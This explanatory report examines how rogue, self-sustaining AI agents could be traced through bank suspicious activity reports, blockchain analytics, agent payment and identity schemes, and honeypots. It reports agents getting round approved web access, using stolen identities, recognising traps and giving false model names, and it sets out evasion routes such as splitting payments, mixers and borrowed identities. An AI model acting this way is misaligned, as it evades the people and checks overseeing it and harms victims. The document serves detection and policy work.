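When an American bank suspects a crime, it files a suspicious activity report (SAR) with FinCEN. Credit unions, casinos, securities brokers and money services businesses, such as money transmitters, must file them too. Of the four organisations in the table, only the bank clearly has this duty. Card networks must run anti-money-laundering programmes, but they have no general duty to file SARs. A processor that only handles merchants' card payments usually falls outside the definition of a money services business, and a GPU rental firm is not a financial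 institution. The firms with the most technical evidence about an agent therefore mostly have no duty to file SARs.

The reporting threshold is $5,000 for most institutions and $2,000 for money services businesses, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026). Related payments count together, so the agent's daily $384 would pass $5,000 on the 14th day. One of the eight smaller accounts, on its own, would not pass $5,000 until the fourth month.

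The amount alone does not require a report. The bank must also suspect, or have reason to suspect, for example, that the money came from crime, that the customer is trying to evade reporting rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose and no reasonable explanation. Renting GPUs has an obvious lawful purpose. Banks must also report cash transactions of more than $10,000, whether or not they are suspicious, but an agent that pays electronically would not trigger that rule.

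A bank normally has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report after it first detects the activity, or up to 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. It must then keep a copy of the report and the supporting documents for five years. The payment records may be the only evidence left by the time anyone investigates, because some model developers delete customers' logs after 30 days.

The form has sections for the suspect's name, address, identity documents and occupation, the dates and amounts, and the type of suspected crime. Newer fields cover network addresses and other technical evidence. The form has no field for indicating that the customer might be an AI agent. An employee who thought of that possibility could raise it in the free-text narrative.

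In most cases, the filer would describe the account holder. If the agent had opened the account with a stolen or invented identity, the filer would be accusing an innocent person or someone who doesn't exist. A bank that discovered the false identity would probably report identity fraud, which would be correct and would explain enough for the bank to close the account and stop investigating.

### Who reads the reports

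Filers submitted 4.8 million SARs in the 2025 fiscal year, or about 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The accounting firm Forvis Mazars gives a lower FinCEN count of 4.1 million for calendar year 2025 in *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). Banks, savings associations and credit unions filed just over half of those. The two counts cover different twelve-month periods, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

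Staff at 464 law enforcement, regulatory and national security agencies can search the reports through FinCEN's tool. They ran about 2.5 million searches in fiscal 2025, while agencies with the data built into their own systems ran another 61 million. But the Treasury Office of Inspector General says users retrieve records by personal identifiers, such as a name, which helps investigators who already have a suspect but not those looking for unknown AI agents.

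Some officials do read reports without starting from a suspect. Teams in 94 federal court districts meet regularly to pick out filings worth investigating, according to the US tax agency, the IRS (2026). In fiscal 2025, 11.7% of the agency's criminal investigations began with a bank's report or another filing under the Bank Secrecy Act.

Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers this a poor return. His *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (2026) estimates that all the filings under the Act in fiscal 2025 started only about 275 IRS investigations. But that figure seems to count only investigations that began with a SAR, while most of the 28.7 million reports are records of large cash transactions. Applying FinCEN's percentages to Anthony's estimate of 2,631 IRS investigations gives about 308 that began with any filing. Of these, 275 began with a SAR,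 or one for every 17,500 SARs filed.

Even the corrected figure understates the reports' use, because it omits investigations by other agencies. The FBI arrested 5,957 people with some connection to the filings that year, but FinCEN does not say how many of those cases began with a filing. Anthony argues that the reports mostly help after someone has noticed a crime. This seems right, so they would probably be most useful against a rogue agent after a victim or a GPU rental firm had given investigators a name the agent had used. The database might then lead them to the agent's bank accounts.

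Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, FinCEN can also ask banks by name about people whom investigators reasonably suspect of money laundering or terrorism. In fiscal 2025, it sent banks the names of 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses, or about nine per subject. Such a search would work even with a false name, as long as the agent had used that name at more than one bank.

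### Secrecy and excess reporting

Disclosing a SAR, or any information that would reveal one exists, is a federal crime, and a wilful violation can bring up to five years in prison. Banks also may not reveal that no report exists, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's *FinCEN Issues New Guidance on Section 314(b) Information Sharing* (2026). A bank therefore could not tell a journalist whether it had reported an AI agent. The ban does not cover the underlying payment records, but banks have other duties to keep those private.

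Suspicious activity reports are kept secret for good reasons. The suspicion may be wrong, and a suspect who learned of the report could move the money, which an AI agent might do within minutes. But because of the secrecy, the lack of publicly known sightings of rogue agents by banks is almost no evidence that banks haven't seen any.

The law pushes banks strongly towards filing. Banks can face large penalties for failing to report a suspicion, and customers cannot successfully sue them for reporting one. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025, including in a case against TD Bank. Many banks therefore file "defensively", to avoid criticism from examiners, and the extra reports can delay review of urgent evidence, according to Mondaq's *SAR Quality Over Quantity*.

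In October 2025, FinCEN and the federal banking regulators issued guidance meant to cut unnecessary filings (PYMNTS, *FinCEN Offers Relief to Banks on ‘Overwhelming’ SARs Filings*, 2025). In April 2026, FinCEN proposed letting institutions concentrate their resources on higher-risk areas (FinCEN, 2026). Both changes could give investigators more time for serious cases, but an AI agent's account with steady income and no complaints might well count as low-risk and so get less attention.

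Banks are an unusual case of the five-step chain from a trace to a report. With the earlier illustrative odds, a bank has a 0.9 chance of recording a trace and a 0.5 chance of noticing something odd. Suppose it then reports the oddity with probability 0.9, and the report always reaches FinCEN, which collects reports from every filer. Some evidence of the agent then has about a 40% chance of ending up in the database. If one bank in ten would recognise an agent, the chance that the evidence arrives with a correct description is only 4%. The remaining 36% is the chance that the report describes a supposed human fraudster, in which case nobody would think to compare it with an AI incident.

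A report can help victims recover money from a rogue agent even if nobody realises that an agent stole it. FinCEN's Rapid Response Program helps victims recover stolen money, including money lost to business email compromise, the fraud that METR used as its example of a rogue agent's income. Victims and their banks reported $362.6 million to the programme in fiscal 2025, and its partners froze half of that.

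### What banks can tell one another

Section 314(b) of the same Act protects registered financial institutions from liability when they share certain information about suspected money laundering or terrorism. On 12 June 2026, FinCEN clarified that they can also share information about suspected fraud. According to the U.S. Treasury, FinCEN's examples of such information include network addresses, logins from distant places and several accounts with similar identifying details.

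This could help with the agent that split its $11,520 bill among eight banks. None of them has much reason to suspect a small hosting bill, but if they shared information, they might find that the same device had opened all eight accounts. Sidley's *Beyond AML* says banks can also share device identifiers and decisions to close accounts, and can do so in real time. McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* adds that the protection covers attempted transactions, so a bank could warn others about an account application it had refused.

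One of the eight banks would have to become suspicious first, and the sharing is voluntary. More than 7,200 institutions had registered in fiscal 2025, but only about 65,000 SARs, or 1.4% of the total, mentioned the programme. GPU rental firms and model developers can't join unless they are also eligible financial institutions. The banks are still not allowed to tell one another about a SAR unless they are preparing it jointly.

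The protection for sharing information about fraud may also be less secure than banks would like, because a court or a later administration could reject FinCEN's reading of the law. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, welcomed the guidance but wants Congress to write the protection into law (Pape, 2026, *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*).

### A searchable phrase for AI agents

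To find a new kind of crime that its form doesn't cover, FinCEN can publish an alert that describes the pattern and asks filers to include a particular phrase in their reports. Analysts can then search for the phrase.

In a November 2024 alert, FinCEN (2024) asked filers to include the term "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in reports involving deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. The term goes in both the field for notes to FinCEN and the narrative. FinCEN had seen an increase since 2023 in reports of criminals using deepfakes, often to get past identity checks. The alert also listed warning signs, such as a photo that matches an online gallery of AI-generated faces, or a customer who tries to switch communication methods during a live video check.

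FinCEN noticed the deepfake trend because bank staff were describing deepfakes in the narratives of their suspicious activity reports before there was a set phrase for reporting them. So FinCEN can notice a new pattern even if the report form has no field for it. But an employee can see a deepfake in a photo or hear one on a call, while an agent that passes its identity check may leave only payments that look like a small company's.

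Some of the 2024 warning signs would also apply to an agent, including answers to a bank's questions that appear to be AI-written, device data that don't match the customer's documents, and coordinated activity across similar accounts. If an agent used a fake face to open an account, the bank might already file a report under the deepfake phrase. It would be hard to distinguish the agent from human criminals who use the same tools.

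FinCEN could easily issue an alert that gives banks a phrase for suspected agents. The alert could ask banks to use the phrase in their reports when an account spends nearly all its income on computing and the bank cannot reach a real person responsible for the account. The second condition is important because many lawful companies would meet the first. An agent could hire someone to appear on a video call, but that would cost it money and create a witness.

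The phrase would make the search much smaller. If 10,000 SARs a year included it, and each took half an hour to read, reading them would take 5,000 hours, or the work of about two and a half full-time employees. Reading all 4.8 million would take about 1,200 employees. Even if only ten of the 10,000 described a real rogue agent, analysts could compare those ten with incidents that developers and victims had reported.

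FinCEN could then publish the overall pattern without revealing any individual report. It did this for suspected human smuggling in August 2026, using 67,540 reports from 2023 to 2025. A similar delay would matter more with agents, because an analysis published a year late might describe accounts they had long since abandoned.

As of early December 2026, FinCEN does not seem to have issued such a phrase or any guidance on reporting rogue agents. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has consulted on changes to its financial crime guide that cover AI, according to a news summary from AMLP Forum. Neither it nor the EU appears to have told banks how to report a suspected rogue agent. PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) reports that on 16 November, financial officials in different parts of the world discussed how institutions can tell whether a customer's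 agent has authority to move money, a question that applies only to agents that have a customer.

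## What public ledgers, agent payment protocols and agent identities reveal

A rogue agent may not need a bank if its clients pay in cryptocurrency and a GPU rental firm accepts it. A blockchain, a public ledger copied across many computers, records those payments. If an agent pays its $384 a day in USDC, a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency with a steady value, here one US dollar) that the company Circle issues, anyone can see the paying and receiving addresses, the amount and the time. The ledger does not show who owns either address or what the money bought. Each address comes from a cryptographic key, and software can generate a new key and address in a fraction of a second without anyone's permission.

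Unlike most other records of an agent, a public ledger is not deleted. A model developer may erase a customer's logs after 30 days, but an investigator who learns an agent's address a year after the payments can still read every payment the agent made from it.

### How analysts attach names to addresses

Companies such as Chainalysis, TRM Labs and Elliptic sell information about who owns blockchain addresses. They start by grouping addresses that seem to have the same owner. In Bitcoin, one payment can draw on coins at several addresses, and the payer needs the key to each, so the "multi-input heuristic" assigns them all to one owner. Another rule is used to find addresses that receive the payer's change. If someone spends a $100 coin on a $60 purchase, the remaining $40 often goes to a new address they own. *Argumentation Schemes for Blockchain Deanonymization* (2023) explains both rules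 and warns against using the first on CoinJoin transactions, in which several people combine their payments.

The analysts then look for a label for the group. The most useful label is usually the name of an exchange, where people buy and sell cryptocurrency, because police can ask the exchange who the customer is. (American exchanges must also file SARs, as banks do, and forged documents can fool their identity checks too.)

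Most payments on newer blockchains have a single sender, so the multi-input rule is useless there and analysts rely more on who first funded an address. For a self-sustaining agent, that funder might be its first client, who would at least know what work the agent did.

Swapping one cryptocurrency for another doesn't necessarily hide the trail. If the agent uses an automated exchange that runs on the blockchain, both halves of the swap appear in the same public transaction. If it moves money to another blockchain, analysts can try to match the deposit on one ledger with the withdrawal on the other by amount and time. Deloitte, which markets Chainalysis's products to governments, advertises this kind of tracing. Tracing gets much harder when the money passes through a mixer, which pools many people's funds, or is converted into a currency such as Monero, whose ledger conceals addresses and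 amounts.

An agent could also move faster than the people following it. TRM Labs' *Autonomous AI Agents and Financial Crime* warns that a misconfigured AI wallet manager could scatter funds across dozens of addresses and several blockchains before its operator noticed. Someone trying to freeze the money would be too late, but the speed matters less to someone reading the ledger afterwards.

#### How reliable the names are

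The grouping rules are less reliable than their wide use suggests. Müller, Elsner and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering*, checked the most popular rule against lists of addresses that European crypto firms were legally required to report. Among the reported addresses alone, the rule never grouped addresses from different firms, and it found 71% of the pairs that belonged together. When the researchers also counted everything else the rule had put in the same groups, precision fell to 0.36 and recall to 0.44, meaning that roughly a third of what the rule grouped together belonged together, and it found less than half of what it should have.

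Commercial labels combine several methods and seem to do better. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) compared Chainalysis's labels with the records of three criminal services that police had seized. Chainalysis had found between 25% and 95% of each service's addresses, and less than 0.5% of its results were false positives. According to a commentary republished by the exchange MEXC, Chainalysis may already have had data from these well-known cases, so the test may overstate its performance. This objection is fair and applies most strongly to new kinds of target.

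So a label is fairly good evidence, but we can infer little from the absence of one. Labels also arrive late. Chainalysis first estimated criminal income in cryptocurrency for 2023 at $24.2 billion. A year later it raised the estimate to $46.1 billion, mostly because it had identified more addresses (*The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025)).

### Why an agent's wallet looks like a script's

A blockchain payment carries a valid signature but no record of why the software signed it. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge 2026, TRM Labs) explains that the entry looks the same whether an AI agent chose to make the purchase or a short script made it on a schedule. Both kinds of software pay around the clock, often in tiny, identical amounts.

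Analysts could look for patterns across many payments, but this is the most disputed part of their work. Bitcoin Magazine, which is openly hostile to Chainalysis, reported that in the prosecution over the mixer Bitcoin Fog, an expert from the rival firm CipherTrace calculated that Chainalysis's grouping by behaviour was off by roughly 64%. TRM Labs concedes in *AI in Crypto Crime Investigations* that when two groups of wallets have a similar structure, one can be an exchange's routine bookkeeping and the other a money-laundering ring.

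The most promising pattern is probably a wallet that earns money from many clients and sends nearly all of it to companies that rent out computers. An analytics firm can search the whole ledger for this pattern, whereas a bank can search only among its own customers. The analytics firm would first need to label the rental companies' addresses, and some of those companies may use a new address for every invoice. Many of the matches would be small software companies. Still, unlike most searches, this one needs no cooperation from the agent, its host or its clients.

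### What the analytics firms sell and publish

The firms have little reason to give names away, because they sell the labels to governments and to exchanges and banks that want to know whether incoming money is linked to crime. Jarod Koopman, a longtime agent at the IRS, told Fortune (2026) that the work would be "infinitely more time-consuming and inefficient" without such tools. TRM Labs built its business by helping law enforcement, and investors now value the company at $2 billion (Roberts (2026), in *TRM Labs valuation doubles to $2 billion*).

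The public gets mostly totals and trends, which also serve as advertising and don't show what any particular agent did. TRM's index of AI use in crypto crime rose 40% in a year, to 54 out of 100, with scammers responsible for most of the increase, according to The Block's *AI adoption in crypto crime rose 40% over the past year* (2026). Elliptic reported in a press release that the number of transactions on agent payment systems rose 522% between 31 May and 31 August 2026.

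An analytics firm that found a rogue agent's wallet while working for the police would presumably stay quiet for as long as the police wanted. If it found one on its own, the publicity could be very valuable. But these firms sometimes publish findings that are bad for business. Hodge's analysis, for example, makes the market for monitoring agents' payments look tiny.

### Agent payment protocols

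An agent payment protocol is a standard that lets software agents pay for goods and services. The main ones differ in whether they link a payment to a person.

#### x402

Coinbase, the American exchange, introduced x402 in May 2025. According to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026), x402 carries by far the most traffic of the new protocols. An agent requests something from a website, such as a page of data, and the website replies with a price and the long-unused status code 402, "Payment Required". The agent signs an authorisation to transfer that amount, usually in USDC, and repeats its request. A company called a facilitator checks the signature, posts the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee. The website then sends the data.

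The agent can use any cryptographic key, so nobody issues it a credential. The seller can log what the agent bought and the network address it came from, but the ledger shows only the payment. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) found that 20 wallets posted nine in ten payments of this type on Base, the blockchain that Coinbase developed. One source had funded all 20, and Bitquery could not determine who owned them. Outsiders therefore haven't identified the company with the broadest view of these agents' payments.

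Circle can intervene more directly, by freezing USDC at any address. Hodge found that 99.6% of the value paid through x402 was in USDC. But Circle would first need a reason to suspect the address, and it checks the identities of only its direct customers.

The ledger may become less informative. Dune's *Market Data Feeds* describes the Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and Tempo, which lets an agent approve a spending limit in advance and then make many small payments without a blockchain transaction for each. The seller and the payment company would be able to see the details of these payments, but the public would not.

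#### AP2, the card networks and ACP

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), launched in September 2025, is meant to prove that a person authorised the purchase. If the shopper is present, the agent fills a basket, the seller signs it to fix the price, and the shopper approves it with a cryptographic signature from their device. If the shopper will be away, they sign instructions beforehand, such as a maximum price and a deadline. The bank or card network can also receive a signed message showing that an agent was involved. Banks currently never see the instructions that a shopping agent disobeys, but they could see them in these signed "mandates".

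Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol addresses a different problem, which is that shops often block automated visitors. Visa vets the agent's provider and lists its public key in a directory. The agent signs its requests to a shop, which checks the signature against the directory. A time stamp and a single-use code stop anyone from reusing an old request. Mastercard's Agent Pay also registers agents, and it replaces the card number with a token that works for one agent acting for one cardholder.

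OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) began as a way to shop inside ChatGPT. The shopper picks a product, ChatGPT sends the order to the seller, and the seller returns the full price. When the shopper confirms, Stripe creates a payment token that only that seller can use, up to a set amount and for a limited time. The seller charges the token and ships the goods. The shopper is a person with a card and usually a delivery address, and OpenAI, Stripe and the seller each have part of the record.

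### Agent identity schemes

Agents can identify themselves when they pay, but most of what they do on the web is free. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard that Cloudflare has promoted, lets an agent sign ordinary web requests. The agent's operator creates a private key for signing and publishes the matching public key on its own website. Each request includes a signature and the location of the public key, and any site the agent visits can use that key to check the signature. A valid signature proves which web domain the agent's operator controls. It doesn't identify the agent's user, although a company such as OpenAI could look that up in its own logs.

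If OpenAI's agents had signed their uploads to RubyGems in May, the registry could have traced the uploads in minutes instead of 123 days. But the agents probably wouldn't have signed them, because the software that handles an agent's approved web access adds the signature, and these agents had found another way to reach the internet.

ERC-8004, a standard in use on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026, lets anyone register an agent. A program on the blockchain issues a numbered token that points to a file, which describes the agent and lists its services and payment address. Clients can then post ratings of the agent. Owners can sell these tokens, so a rogue agent could buy an established identity.

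In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied about 173,000 agent registrations made on three blockchains up to 13 May. Depending on the blockchain, between 3% and 15% had a valid file and at least one service that a client could contact, which left roughly 12,000 agents in all. Between 59% and 91% of the reviewers who rated agents showed signs of being fakes under common control, and a typical fake rating cost less than six cents. A third registry, for independent checks of agents' work, was not yet running. By late 2026, ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day* counted about 1.7 million registrations, 12% of them with a readable description.

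Researchers have proposed identity systems that would record more. Chan and colleagues, in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), suggested an ID for each running instance of an AI system, so that someone dealing with it could look up its safety record and whom to contact if it malfunctioned. South and colleagues, in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), proposed extending the technology behind "sign in with Google" buttons, with one token to identify the user, another to identify the agent, and a third to state what the user has allowed the agent to do. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes also linking an agent's identity to its software version, control of its wallet and evidence of its past behaviour. An investigator could answer most of their questions from such a record, but no widely used registry contains one.

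| Scheme | Who issues the agent's credential | Who keeps the log | Does it name a responsible person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x402 | Nobody; the agent can make its own key | The public ledger, the seller, the facilitator | No |
| AP2 | The user signs the mandate | The seller and the payment companies | Yes, to the payment companies |
| Visa and Mastercard | The card network | The card network, the bank, the seller | Yes, the cardholder |
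| ACP | Stripe or another payment company | OpenAI or another assistant's provider, the payment company, the seller | Yes, the buyer |
| Web Bot Auth | The operator, for itself | The websites it visits and their security companies | No, only a web domain |
| ERC-8004 | A program, to anyone who pays the fee | The public ledger | Only if the owner volunteers it |
| Academic proposals | The agent's provider or an identity company | The issuer and the services that check the ID | Usually |

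### How many agents are really paying

Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025, and more than 87% of them were for less than ten cents (Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*). It interpreted faster spending and repeat deposits as signs that developers were using agents for ongoing work.

Much of this traffic is people paying themselves. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced where the money on Base came from and ended up. It classed 21% of payments as fictitious, because a wallet paid itself or the money circulated in a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets. In one group, one funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to one address, which returned 98% of the money to the funder. Wallets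 like these could also show fast spending and repeat deposits, the two signs Chainalysis used, so those signs are weak evidence of real demand.

Faking the traffic is cheap because the facilitator pays the fees. Ling and colleagues calculate that anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments for about $356,000. Elliptic's 522% growth figure also measures the number of transactions, which is the easiest number to inflate.

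| Count | Coverage | Total | After removing tests and internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million payments, $44.1 million | $12.8 million reached someone outside the payer's group; $188,000 of it reached a service in the main catalogue |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, from May 2025 | 198.9 million payments, $52.7 million | $25.6 million looked like commerce; 0.6% to 7.5% of that looked like agents |
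| Bitquery | Five blockchains, August 2026 | 18.3 million payments, $2.59 billion | $317 million without one transfer service; about 2.2 million tiny payments outside two repetitive loops |

Bitquery's dollar total is much higher because it counted every payment with the same kind of signature, including large transfers between blockchains. Hodge estimates that agents accounted for between $154,000 and $1.9 million over more than a year. Outsiders can't make a similar count of card purchases made through AP2, ACP or the card networks' schemes, because those records are private.

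Hodge's tests also show how easily a search for agents could miss a rogue one. Even the looser test counted a wallet as an agent's only if its payments varied and averaged less than a dollar. An agent that paid $384 every day for GPUs would fail both conditions, and Hodge's method would treat it as ordinary automation.

### Agents that never enrol

The identity schemes record agents that somebody has enrolled. An enrolled agent can still go rogue, for example if a company's shopping assistant starts buying things nobody wanted. The signed mandates and tokens would then make the misconduct quite easy to reconstruct. A self-sustaining agent has no operator to enroll it and no reason to register honestly. It would either appear in these records under a stolen or borrowed identity or attract attention because it had none.

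Agents have already used stolen identities, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. An agent with a stolen signing key would pass every check described above, and its actions would appear in the log under the key owner's name until the owner noticed. Borrowing an identity may be even easier, since an agent could pay someone to register it and pass the identity check.

How suspicious a missing identity looks depends on what share of lawful agents are registered. Suppose a million agents visit a website, and 100 of them are rogue and unregistered. If 5% of the lawful agents are registered, about one unregistered agent in 9,500 is rogue. At 99% it is about one in 101, and at 99.9% about one in 11. A missing identity is therefore almost useless as a signal until nearly all lawful agents are registered. Of the 39,843 payers that ASPERN tracked, it could match 584 (1.5%) to a named agent. The odds are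 worse if a rogue agent can pass for a person by using an ordinary browser, because the website must then look for it among human visitors too.

Defenders of these schemes can reply that they are meant to help catch rogue agents indirectly. Registration lets a website set aside the traffic it can account for and focus on the rest. If shops, banks and software registries also refused unregistered agents, a rogue agent would have to steal an identity or hire a person, and either could expose it. The issuer could then cancel the credential everywhere at once. The consultancy KPMG lists warning signs that the wrong party is using a credential, such as use from an unfamiliar place or device, or a burst of activity right after sign-up.

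The reply is strongest for cards, where the networks can already refuse a payment and cancel a token. It is much weaker for x402, because a seller who has received a valid payment for a page of data has little reason to refuse an anonymous customer. Some of the warning signs have also become less useful. Chainalysis found that about two-thirds of new x402 wallets now spend within an hour of receiving money, so a burst of activity after sign-up is normal customer behavior. Use from an unfamiliar device is a better sign, but an agent running on the victim's own computer would not trigger it.

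## What threat intelligence companies and attacked organisations can see

An agent that never registers anywhere still leaves traces on the computers it attacks. The owners of those computers hold some of this evidence, but threat intelligence companies, which study hackers and sell their findings to businesses and governments, hold more. Many of these companies also sell security software or investigate break-ins for victims. They already look for intruders, which banks and cloud firms mostly do not, but they would see little of an agent that attacked nobody.

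### Five sources of evidence

| Source | How it works | What it would show of an agent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors on customers' machines | Security software records programs, files and connections | The agent's commands, in order and with exact times | Its instructions and model, if they are on another machine |
| Decoy systems (honeypots) | The company puts a fake target online and records every visitor | Everything the agent sends to the decoy | Agents that choose other targets |
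| Malware collections | People and companies upload suspicious files | Programs the agent wrote, with any prompts inside them | Who wrote a program, and whether anyone used it |
| Internet scanning | A scanner contacts public addresses and records what answers | A model server that the agent left open to the internet | Anything behind a firewall |
| Incident response | Specialists examine a victim's logs and disks | The fullest record of one attack | Whatever the agent erased, and its other victims |

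Sensors would be most informative if an agent hijacked a machine they run on, because they might record the agent's own software at work, which few other observers could do. They are less effective against an agent the customer installed. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* warns that security products that predate language models were not built to treat a company's own agents as attackers. The security company Elastic recommends watching for outcomes, such as a program collecting passwords, even when the program is an approved coding assistant.

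Investigators also occasionally get hold of an attacker's machine. According to Biasini's *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (2026), Cisco's Talos group has collected logs of the prompts that hackers typed into Claude Code and similar tools. Investigators can use such logs to establish whether a person was directing the AI, but the logs are rare. In many incidents, the sensors show no sign of AI help, according to Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026).

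### The ransomware that came from a university

On 26 August 2025, the Slovak security company ESET announced what it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. (Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them.) ESET had found samples of it on VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload a suspicious file for antivirus products to check. The program, which ESET named PromptLock, sent written requests to an open-weight model from OpenAI and ran the scripts the model wrote in reply.

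About a week later, ESET updated its announcement. Researchers at New York University had told the company that PromptLock closely resembled their own prototype, which they had uploaded to VirusTotal while testing it.

ESET understood the program correctly and said from the start that it looked like a proof of concept. But a file in a malware collection comes with no record of who made it or why. That missing information could also lead analysts to dismiss a real agent's early attempts as research. Since PromptLock, anyone who finds AI-driven malware without a victim has good reason to suspect that a university made it, and will usually be right.

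### Honeypots for AI agents

Nobody has a lawful reason to log in to a honeypot, which is a decoy server, so there are few innocent users to mistake for a rogue agent. But honeypots do attract researchers. SecurityWeek reported that the threat intelligence firm GreyNoise recorded more than 91,000 attack sessions on its honeypots between October 2025 and January 2026. GreyNoise thought that security researchers or bug hunters had probably run one of the two main campaigns.

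*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes the best-known honeypot for AI agents, which comes from Palisade Research. Decoy servers at ten internet addresses appeared to accept remote logins. The welcome message, some files and the output of some commands contained a request for any AI reading it to enter a meaningless command, "cat8193". One version also required the name of the first US president, which an ordinary script could not supply. The servers then prompted visitors who complied to write a poem about their original purpose, to try to get agents to reveal their instructions.

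A curious person could also obey the planted text, so the researchers timed the replies. Their own test agents usually answered within 1.7 seconds, too fast for someone who has to read and type. Palisade calls a visitor that obeys the text a "potential" agent, and one that also replies quickly a "confirmed" agent.

The latest counts on Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* dashboard, which run to December 2025, are 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones. That is about one potential agent per 1.2 million interactions. The 14 detections came from seven addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 attackers.

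These numbers are weak evidence of how common AI attackers are. The older and more widely used internet numbering system has about 3.7 billion usable addresses. An agent that attacked a million of them at random would have about a 0.3% chance of hitting at least one of ten decoys. With 10,000 decoys, the chance would be about 93%, although an agent that chose its targets for a reason might still miss them all. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), mainly from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommend that companies with existing honeypots start collecting data on agents, which seems a cheap way to widen the search.

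#### Traps that ask for a name

The planted instructions have also become less effective. In November 2026, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, in *Say Shibboleth*, tried a similar message on agents running five recent models. In 30 runs, no agent gave its true model name. Every agent recognised the message as an attempt to manipulate it, and in 12 of the 21 runs whose reasoning the researchers analysed, the agent also called the server a trap. The agents sent 27 replies, some blank and some with a false name. Any reply would still expose an AI, but an agent that knows it is in a trap can leave or warn others.

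Their alternative is a decoy service that asks which model is connecting, as if this were a routine technical requirement, and releases its fake passwords only after getting an answer. On the same task, the agent gave its model's true name in 14 of 15 runs. The decoy can also have the agent write something, such as a record of planned maintenance, and compare the style with samples from known models.

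Across 15 models, the two methods together identified the right model in 90% to 92% of runs. Writing style alone did so in only 45% of runs on one decoy and 54% on another. But the combined method accepted any plausible name an agent gave, so its accuracy fell to 8% when the researchers told agents on one decoy to lie. Accuracy rose back to 79% when the method accepted a name only if it belonged to a model whose writing was already on file.

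The experiment included no human attackers or ordinary scripts, so it can't show how often the method would mistake either for an agent. A small live deployment has recorded real attacks, including one by an agent running DeepSeek-V4.1. Pasquini and colleagues don't say how many attacks it recorded, so there is still no 2026 count to compare with Palisade's.

### The signs of an agent and their error rates

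For some of the signs that analysts use most, nobody seems to have published an error rate.

| Sign | What it might distinguish | Measured error | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast replies | Software from people | None published | A script; most ordinary bots in Palisade's data were just as fast |
| Odd errors, such as repeating a step that had worked | Agents from careful people | None published | A faulty script or a tired person |
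| Generated text in commands | AI-written from hand-typed commands | None published for real attacks | A person pasting from a chatbot |
| Obeying planted instructions | Agents from scripts | No true name in 30 runs; false alarms unmeasured | A curious person |
| Stated model name | One model from another | 10% to 16%, if nobody has told the agent to lie | A false or outdated name |
| Writing style | One model from another | 46% to 55%, among 15 models | A similar model |
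| Choice of commands | One family of models from another | 2%, among seven families | A model outside the test |
| Handling of delays and passwords | One agent program from another | 8%, among four programs | Unusual settings |

The 2% figure comes from a separate study that Pasquini and colleagues describe. That study tested one model per family in a single scenario, and the figure would probably be worse in real attacks. The last row concerns the software that connects a model to its tools. A decoy can leave a request unanswered for 150 seconds and record when the software gives up. It can also offer a fake password and check whether the password comes back shortened, because some agent programs hide part of a password before the model reads it.

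Elastic lists repeated steps and malformed commands among the signs of an AI agent in the Hugging Face attack, and advises analysts to treat them as context for other evidence. This is sensible because a clumsy human intruder can also produce both.

AI-generated text is easiest to spot when there is human text to compare it with. Symantec's *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* (2026) describes a break-in that September in which the attackers first typed misspelled commands, and security software blocked every program they tried to run. The next day, for almost two hours, they sent long, error-free scripts with neatly labelled output and comments that read like a model's reasoning. Symantec concluded that the attackers had switched to AI. The typing errors also show that people were involved, which nobody could have told from the second day's scripts alone.

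Attackers can fake some signs of an AI agent. The internet company Akamai found ordinary malware whose traffic imitated calls to an AI service, apparently because such calls are now so common that they look innocent. An analyst who relied on that traffic alone would have mistaken the malware for an AI agent.

Correctly identifying the model is only a small part of attributing an attack. The developer of a private model can search its logs for the attack, but thousands of people may be running an open-weight model. None of the signs in the table shows whether an agent is acting on someone's orders, so an observer would need to read the agent's instructions to find out.

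### Decoy AI servers and the agent of October 2026

Security companies have found a way to see, for a while, what a model developer can see of an agent: they run a decoy model server. An agent that uses the server without permission sends the company its instructions and recent history with every request.

Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* reports that between March and May 2026, decoys caught three operators who were using them to run hacking agents. The security company Sysdig captured the instructions for each stage of an attacker's hacking tool through a model server that required no password.

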